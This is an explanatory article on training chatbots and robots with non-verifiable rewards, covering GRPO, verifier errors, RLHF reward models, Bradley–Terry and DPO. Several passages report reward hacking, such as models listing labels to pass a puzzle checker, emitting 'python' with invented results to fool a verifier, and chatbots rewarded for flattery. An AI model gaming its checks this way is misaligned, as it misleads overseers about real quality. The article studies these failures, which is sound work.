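# Reinforcement learning without verifiable rewards, in chatbots and robots

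## What a reward must do, and when a task fails to supply one

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system makes an attempt, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Supervised learning needs an example of the right output for every input, but reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it can teach things that nobody can demonstrate well. It can just as easily teach the wrong thing if the score is a poor measure of the result.

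In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or running code against tests. Such a program is called a verifier, and the score it computes is a verifiable reward. Much of what people want from a chatbot or a household robot has no verifier. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to decline a friend's wedding invitation without hurting her, or give a two-armed robot a crumpled T-shirt to fold. No available program can reliably mark either result right or wrong, so researchers train on substitutes such as human preferences, written criteria, evaluations by other models, and readings from the robot's sensors. How far to trust a substitute depends on how training uses the reward.

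### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. A chatbot's policy takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A robot's policy takes camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movement. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a full reply or one try at folding a shirt. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase.

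A value function is a model that predicts how much reward is still to come from the current situation. For example, a shirt with both sleeves tucked in has a higher value than a heap, although neither has earned any reward yet. The advantage is how much better an action or a rollout turned out than expected. A score of 7 is worse than expected on a prompt where the policy usually gets 9, but better than expected where it usually gets 3. Training on advantages makes the first reply less likely and the second more likely, whereas training on raw scores would push both up, and the difference would emerge only after a great many samples.

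Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for language models, estimates the expected reward with a value function trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two reasons for dropping the value function. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token because usually only the last token of a reply receives a score. The paper's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), instead samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected reward.

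Suppose the policy writes four replies to the wedding question, and they score 9, 1, 3 and 3 out of 10. The mean is 4, so the differences from the mean are +5, −3, −1 and −1. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation, a measure of spread: the squared differences are 25, 9, 1 and 1, their average is 9, and the square root of that is 3. In general,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

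and here the four advantages come to about +1.67, −1, −0.33 and −0.33. Every token in a reply then receives that reply's advantage. The update makes each token of the 9-point reply more likely and each token of the others less likely, including any perfectly good sentence in the reply that scored 1. Two brakes limit the change. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the favoured direction, the formula gives no further gain for moving it in that round. A KL penalty also charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. After the update the policy writes a fresh group of replies, and the cycle repeats.

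Small choices in this arithmetic matter more when the scores are subjective. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that the estimate depends on the group's size, the diversity of its rewards and the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the squares by three instead of four, as many statistics packages do, lowers the top advantage in the example from 1.67 to 1.44. Dividing by the standard deviation has a more serious effect. Scores of 4.5, 3.7, 3.9 and 3.9 produce exactly the same four advantages as 9, 1, 3 and 3. If the scores come from a judge, a language model that grades outputs, and they vary by half a point from one reading to the next, GRPO can train on that noise as strongly as on a real difference in quality.

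A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this gives less weight to prompts where nearly every attempt fails and a few succeed, which may be the prompts a model can learn the most from. If one of sixteen answers is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it.

If all four replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that groups with identical scores are common even when the verifier is correct, and that DAPO, a popular variant, filters them out.

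### What a clean reward needs

The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. It kept the existing procedure for training on human preferences but replaced the reward model, a network usually trained on human comparisons to output a reward, with a deterministic check of the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also used rule-based rewards. Its rules compared the model's boxed maths answer with the correct one, or ran its program against test cases, and added a reward for the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

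A reward that works this well meets five conditions. It matches the goal, gives the same behavior the same score each time, takes little enough compute to run on a very large number of rollouts, arrives soon after the actions it scores, and stays accurate when optimization pushes the policy toward any errors in the reward.

A reward can fail to match the goal even when checking looks easy. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that call for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output labeled each train correctly. Models trained with RLVR began listing the labels one by one, which passes the check without giving a rule.

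The reward must be quick to compute because group sampling produces so many answers to score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement alone, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A person who spent one minute scoring each answer would need about 44 working years. A single robot that took two minutes to fold a shirt would need 20 years of nonstop work to fold that many, not counting the time to score the folds.

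| Condition | Final answer to a maths problem | Chatbot's reply | Robot's folded shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the goal | Mostly, though a right answer can rest on bad reasoning | Only through a stand-in, such as a rater's preference | Yes, if a person looks; a camera-based score is a stand-in |
| Same answer twice | Yes | Raters and judges vary | Fairly stable for a botched fold, less so for neatness |
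| Cheap | Yes | With a judge, fairly; with people, no | No: every attempt costs robot time and someone must crumple the shirt again |
| Soon | At the end of a long text | At the end of the reply; any effect on the friendship comes much later | After minutes of movement |
| Right under search | Mostly, with gaps in the checker | Weakest point | Depends on what the camera or model can miss |

Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train a model to do it. The list has five properties: objective truth, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a continuous reward that can rank solutions. A continuous reward addresses the problem of identical scores because it can separate four replies that all fail a pass-or-fail test. Wei uses "low noise" to mean that the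 check correlates tightly with the quality of the solution. That correlation may not survive training, because the model can learn to write outputs on which the check no longer agrees with quality.

### Random errors and errors that pay

An inconsistent reward is usually far less harmful than one that fails to resist search. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes what the two have in common and leaves a gap of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Training still moves in the right direction, but with less force. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J. It is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of noisy verifiers, advises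 builders to estimate J early, because no amount of extra computing will help if J is zero or below.

Some policies can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard maths test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was still positive.

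When errors follow a pattern, however, the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them. This requires no intention, because the policy samples many variants, some happen to trigger the error and score well, and the update makes those variants more common. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was perfect except that it also accepted any output containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and kept doing arithmetic, but progress stalled. By Gupta and Joshi's account, it ended at 64.3% correct, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and ended at 0.6%. The verifier's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Very few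 early outputs contained "python", so that flaw initially caused few errors.

A builder would therefore like to know which flaws will spread, but the literature is divided on whether training merely inherits the wrong answers a model already gave or amplifies them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that either can happen, depending on how many questions share the same accepted wrong answer. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication questions, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each question. Before training, wrong answers held 12.8% of the probability the network gave to accepted answers. Training cut that share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one question, but raised it to 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64.

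The group comparison is again the mechanism. When the verifier rejects an answer, that answer scores below the group mean and the update makes it less likely. Because every question shares the same weights, the updates from different questions add up. The 16.0% differs from the starting rate by no more than its margin of error, but the amplification was clear at a higher learning rate. A toy of this size can't show what happens in a large chatbot. If the mechanism carries over, a judge that favors a confident opening on every prompt is more dangerous than one that makes an odd mistake about a single topic.

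DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it saw policies exploit them. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The planted words and the train puzzles show that this resistance depends on the particular rule, and that a rule with a gap can fail as badly as a learned reward model.

### Absent, delayed and unverifiable rewards

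People often describe all three of these troubles as "having no reward", and they call for different repairs.

A reward is absent when the training program never receives one, even if people agree on the goal. A person can see that a shirt is folded, but a robot's training program receives only pixel values and motor readings, none of which measures whether the shirt is folded. A simulator often removes this difficulty because it already stores the position of every part of the simulated cloth. With a real shirt, somebody must add a measurement, which could come from a person pressing a button, a sensor, or a model trained to recognise success.

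A delayed reward is correct and available, but it comes long after the actions that earned it. This happens even in maths. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens before the verifier checked the boxed answer, and GRPO then gives every token the same credit, so a correct answer also reinforces any unhelpful steps that preceded it. For the robot, a bad crease at the end of a three-minute attempt may result from a poor grip in the first ten seconds. A more accurate judge of the finished shirt would not identify that grip. The robot needs a way to assign credit to earlier actions, and the value function that GRPO dropped can help with this.

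The wedding reply is unverifiable because no rule separates good replies from bad ones. Two sensible people may prefer different replies and both have reasons. The full text is available as soon as the policy finishes, so the wording is neither hidden nor late, and better sensors or credit assignment would not supply the missing rule. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts and turn it into a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quality actually wanted. A proxy allows reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score without raising the quality.

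Real tasks combine these problems. The reward for folding the shirt is absent and delayed, and it is also partly unverifiable if the fold has to be neat enough for a shop display. Preparation can also move a task from one condition to another. In Wei's example, checking a proposed answer to a competition maths problem from scratch may take as long as solving it, but checking it against an answer key takes a moment.

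### Verifiability as a matter of degree

Programming tasks with tests are supposed to have clearly verifiable rewards. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

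In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. One problem asked for an improvement to a diagram tool, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name failed immediately. In 18.8% the tests were too broad. One of these problems came from a fix to the mathematics library SymPy that addressed three faults. The problem description covered only one, but the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% had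 other defects.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked for their difficulty, and bad tests are one of the things that make a problem difficult. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the other 362 were not audited. OpenAI sometimes blames the tests and sometimes "test design and/or problem description". The SymPy case suggests why. Its tests suited the original repair and became wrong when someone paired them with a shorter description. Whether a task is verifiable depends on how well the check fits the request, so it can't be judged from the check alone.

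A set like this understates what models can do, and training on such tests would reward remembering the original repair over writing a good one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the nearly impossible problems, and in its reasoning on one of them the model recalled release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. The same tests also accept some wrong repairs. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found a known-incorrect repair able to pass on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems. OpenAI has since done a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended.

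Even in mathematics, how reliably an answer can be verified depends on the checker. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a checker that compares strings may reject one of them. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Another study in their survey compared a rule-based checker with a judge on the same maths test. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

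*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, training curves cannot reveal a bad check. Two worlds can have the same verifier, prompts, answers, rewards and updates, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. A monitor that uses only the training record cannot distinguish them, so information about correctness has to come from outside. In the paper's experiments, labels for even part of the accepted answers were enough to move training back toward correct ones. Those labels become outdated as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, a checker working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one.

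## Turning human comparisons of replies into a reward

Nobody can label a reply to the wedding question as correct, but people can say which of two replies they would rather send. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward. It trains a reward model to predict which reply in a pair people will choose, then uses that model to score the replies people don't have time to read.

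### Why people choose instead of giving marks

A choice between two replies records only which one is better. Scores out of ten also record by how much, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, for 10% of the items, while another used them for 81%. A reward model trained on pooled scores would treat some of these habits as differences between the items. Comparisons keep these habits out of the data, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner. Agreement in the study was modestly higher with comparisons. Each rater's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them.

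The format also changes what people notice. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7, first for replies on their own and then for replies side by side. The two sets of scores implied different verdicts in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they can see a second reply. Comparisons are easier to pool than scores for single replies, but they may favour qualities that stand out when two replies are side by side.

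### From a backflip to a chatbot

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took the established idea of learning from human rankings and scaled it up to deep neural networks. The team, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise even though it is hard to write a formula that rewards one.

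A person watched two clips of Hopper moving, each one or two seconds long, and could pick one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. If the person declined, the program discarded the pair. A reward model learned to predict the person's choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. The next clips came from the policy's new attempts. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

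A backflip has no true score to check against, so the team also used eight standard robot simulations whose reward formulas they knew but hid from the policy. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as those trained on the real formula. The team then tried training the reward model on each clip's exact score instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

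The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team used only comparisons from the start of training, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned from early play, which was quite different from the play it later had to score.

OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended it to whatever customers asked for. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a version of GPT-3. Labellers preferred its replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred replies from a small InstructGPT even to those from a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

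### How OpenAI collected the comparisons

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and split the data by user, so nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine replies from the model. Ranking saves reading time because K replies contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 36 pairs are not independent, since each reply appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update solved the problem.

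About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test did the labelling, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Much of what the reward favours depends on the labellers' instructions. OpenAI asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward model learned different priorities from those the evaluators applied. Instructions also don't settle close cases. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons of their own, but labellers who understood the task in much the same way still disagreed a good deal.

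*Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, describes a more recent form. Annotators first score each reply from 1 to 5 and can mark common failures. They then compare the two replies on a five-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The replies appear in random order because people can favour a position on the screen. Cohere used this form to evaluate finished models, but anyone collecting training data faces the same biases.

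The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. The team removed the last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The labels record only which reply people preferred, not a number for each reply.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and can also describe contests between sports teams. It gives each competitor a positive strength s and assumes that

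P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B),

so a reply twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the model sets s = exp(r), where r is the reward and exp(r) means e raised to the power r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Training looks for the rewards that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per pair. Reversing the sign, so that smaller is better, gives the loss for one pair:

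loss = −ln P(chosen reply beats rejected reply).

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a wedding reply that thanks the friend warmly and 0.4 to a curt one. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the warm reply 69% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeller chooses the warm reply, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the labeller chooses the curt one.

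Each label raises the chosen reply's reward relative to the other's. The size of this push is one minus the probability that the model gave to that choice, so it is 0.31 for a warm-reply vote and 0.69 for a curt-reply vote. If 69 out of 100 people choose the warm reply, the pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8. The gap in reward therefore measures how consistently people choose one reply over the other, which can differ from how much better that reply is.

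People also sometimes pick the worse option by mistake, even when the difference in quality is large. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of people's choices were random, which keeps every predicted preference between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken click can't produce an enormous loss.

Adding 5 to both rewards gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the prediction, the loss and the pushes stay the same. (Doubling the rewards would change them, since a gap of 1.6 predicts 83%.) Labellers only compare replies to the same prompt, so the rewards would fit the data equally well with a different constant added for each prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good, and a reply that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 1 on another. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that human-written replies averaged zero, but using the same shift for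 every prompt doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the average score for each prompt.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both replies to answer the same prompt. Comparing replies across prompts would put their rewards on a common scale, and the paper shows that, under its assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality on average. In practice, these comparisons are hard to make, because a labeller might have to decide whether a tactful refusal of one request is better than a recipe given in answer to another.

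### How much agreement there is to learn

To test a reward model, developers hold back some pairs of replies from training and count how often the model gives the higher reward to the reply people chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, so little of what the models learned was specific to individual labellers.

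The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a reward model may be able to predict their choices more accurately than that. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picks the more popular reply about 84% of the time (0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726), and a model that always predicted the more popular reply would also score about 84%. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible score would be 72.6%. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires several labels per pair, and OpenAI had most pairs labelled only once because of the cost. At least some disagreement is random error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the majority view of three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeller.

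Other datasets show similar agreement. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual range at 60–75%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, agreed on 70% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86% when judging harmlessness.

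High accuracy on held-out pairs shows that the reward model predicts its labellers' choices well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that those choices may still not capture what the builder cares about, and that testing with the same group of people can't reveal this.

### Accuracy of current reward models

Public tests of reward models have become harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks a model to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall. It recognised 98.4% of the on-topic replies, but only 77.6% of the correct maths answers and 66.3% of the replies that followed a precise instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0% for its own system, built on a general language model.

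These scores mostly measure whether a model can recognise correct answers. Malik and colleagues avoided human preferences because such preferences are subjective, and chose the good replies using programs, majority votes, language models and manual checks. Scores for matters of taste are lower. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on everyday subjective requests, and they scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, compared with 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Proprietary models may do better. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted people's votes on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of maths pairs, while a proprietary model belonging to the paper's own team reached 74% and 88%.

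The wedding reply also needs a tone that suits the friend. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four replies to each request in different styles, and then four versions of the prompt, each suited to one of the replies. One version is a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable reply in 70% of pairs, but ranked it first among all four only 49% of the time.

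Reward models can also mistake polish for quality. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), RM-Bench makes the weaker reply look more polished. In scores that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B fell from 91.9% on easy pairs to 70.1% on hard ones. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 88.9% to 42.1%, worse than guessing.

Reasoning before scoring may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed objective differences in quality from pairs of creative texts and found that standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% for models that wrote out their reasoning first. In Zhou and Li's test, standard reward models outperformed general language models prompted to judge.

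An accurate reward model may not train a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 sampled answers, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained policies with 17 reward models, and the results were similar for every reward model that scored between about 50% and 69%. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when the policy came from a different base model than they did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse chatbots after training. These tests are better for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing between good ones.

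### What a choice leaves out

A comparison counts the same whether the labeller finds one reply slightly smoother or finds the other insulting. The Bradley–Terry model gives two replies very different rewards only when labellers consistently prefer the same one, so a spelling mistake that everyone notices can lower a reply's reward more than bad advice that half the labellers miss.

The obvious fix is to ask raters how much better the preferred reply is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that labels are more reliable when the stated preference is stronger. That study tested its models only on the stronger preferences. Weak preferences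 can still be useful for training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse.

Pooling comparisons can hide differences between people. Suppose 100 people compare a short wedding reply, a warm one and an effusive one. From best to worst, 60 rank them short, warm, effusive, and 40 rank them warm, effusive, short, so most people prefer the short reply to the warm one. But if everyone judges every pair, the warm reply gets 140 votes (40 over the short reply and 100 over the effusive one), and the short reply gets 120. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives the warm reply about 0.3 more reward than the short one, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer the warm reply to the short one, when only 40% do.

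Ranking options by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that Bradley–Terry training applies this rule implicitly when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as which group a labeller belongs to. The result can be a sensible compromise, as it is here, where nobody ranks the warm reply last. But the winner depends on which other replies the labellers saw. Without the effusive reply, the short one would win. The votes also don't show how much the forty would mind a curt refusal.

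One response is to label separate qualities. For *DMoERM*, annotators scored texts on five qualities, including readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. They agreed with each other more on each quality than people who gave only an overall preference agreed on that preference, and their overall preferences also agreed more. This helps with random disagreement, but a shared checklist may also raise agreement by narrowing what people consider. Somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

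Another response is to model the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' reward model produces a distribution of possible scores for each reply. The distribution was more likely to split into separate clusters where human annotators disagreed more, and the team reports that training with this reward model improved the policy. Developers can use the distribution to set aside contested pairs, or to prefer replies that score well even at its low end, but it doesn't show which side the current user would take. Users' feedback supplies some of that information. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations, without labelled pairs, and they performed about as well as conventional ones. However, users also reward flattery, which is a problem to address when training the chatbot.

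Preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single score per reply can't represent this. Bradley–Terry gives all three replies the same reward, because each wins half its comparisons, and so predicts 50% odds for every pair. Having each labeller rank the replies, as OpenAI did, rules out cycles in one person's answers but not in the pooled data. A judge that reads two replies together can represent a cycle, though training still needs a score for each reply. Tests with one designated winner per prompt can't show how often cycles occur.

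### Errors that labellers cannot see

The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalise large motor forces. People comparing video clips can't see these forces, so their choices could not have taught the penalty, and the team removed it. A chatbot's reply can also contain faults that are hard to see, such as an invented source or a subtly wrong dose. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labellers to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked. This keeps out some bad labels but leaves the reward model with little guidance on the topics where errors are hardest to spot.

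Labellers may instead reward replies that sound careful. OpenAI told its labellers to favour replies that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT gave hedged answers to simple questions. When it was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its reply began with the claim that nobody could predict the result accurately.

Adding voters reduces random errors but doesn't reveal a fault that they all miss. Better-informed labellers can help, but expertise alone doesn't resolve every close comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from one person pointing out an error and some from one person deferring to the other, but the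 agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

When a program can check part of a reply, using it for that part is safer than relying on a reward model. The top reward model in RewardBench 2's original results misjudged about a third of the cases testing precise instructions, whereas a single line of code can check whether a reply contains the letter u.

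## Training a chatbot on a preference reward, and where it goes wrong

A reward model can score any reply, but its scores are most reliable for replies like the ones people compared. Training changes what the policy writes, so the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores very inaccurately. The usual objective therefore combines the reward with a KL penalty.

### Reward minus a charge for drift

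For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the replies the policy writes, where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing reply y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could settle on one high-scoring answer to each prompt.

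This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only two wedding replies are possible, the warm one with a reward of 1.2 and the curt one with 0.4, and the reference model writes the curt one 80% of the time. With β = 1, the warm reply gets a weight of 0.2 × exp(1.2), or about 0.66, and the curt one gets 0.8 × exp(0.4), or about 1.19. The best policy therefore writes the warm reply 36% of the time. With β = 0.2, it writes it 93% of the time.

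The best probability for the warm reply is 36%, because at that point both replies have the same reward after the penalty. Raising the warm reply from 20% to 36% subtracts ln(0.36/0.2), or about 0.58, from its reward, leaving 0.62. The curt reply has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and adds 0.22 to its reward, for a total of 0.62 as well. Moving more probability in either direction would gain nothing.

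Nobody can apply the formula directly to a chatbot, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO approach the solution by sampling replies instead.

### Learning from comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also works backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

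The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

r_A − r_B = β ln(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β ln(π*(B) / π_ref(B)).

In the wedding example, this gives 0.58 − (−0.22) = 0.80, the same gap as between the original rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model, and adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict people's choices. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gap is zero and the prediction for every pair is 50%. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model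 could degenerate.

The reference model writes two replies to each prompt, people pick the one they prefer, and the builder chooses β and minimises the loss. Training needs no separate reward model and no new replies. If the comparisons come from a public collection of another model's replies, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their model on the preferred replies and use the result as the reference.

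A policy can have a low DPO loss and still be bad, because the loss depends only on the replies in the labelled pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible replies. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the preferred reply a probability of 0.1, the rejected one zero, and the third 0.9, even though the reference model never writes the third. PPO would not learn this policy, because its penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

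The DPO loss also measures the policy's improvement relative to the reference model, which may strongly favour the rejected reply. In the wedding example, the best policy at β = 1 still writes the curt reply 64% of the time, although people prefer the warm one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent only when the best policy under the RLHF objective favours the replies people prefer. Otherwise, the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy still favours the rejected reply.

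### When to choose each route

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO in theory, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy is capable enough but the reward model is not, DPO has the advantage. The second case is realistic, since InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion.

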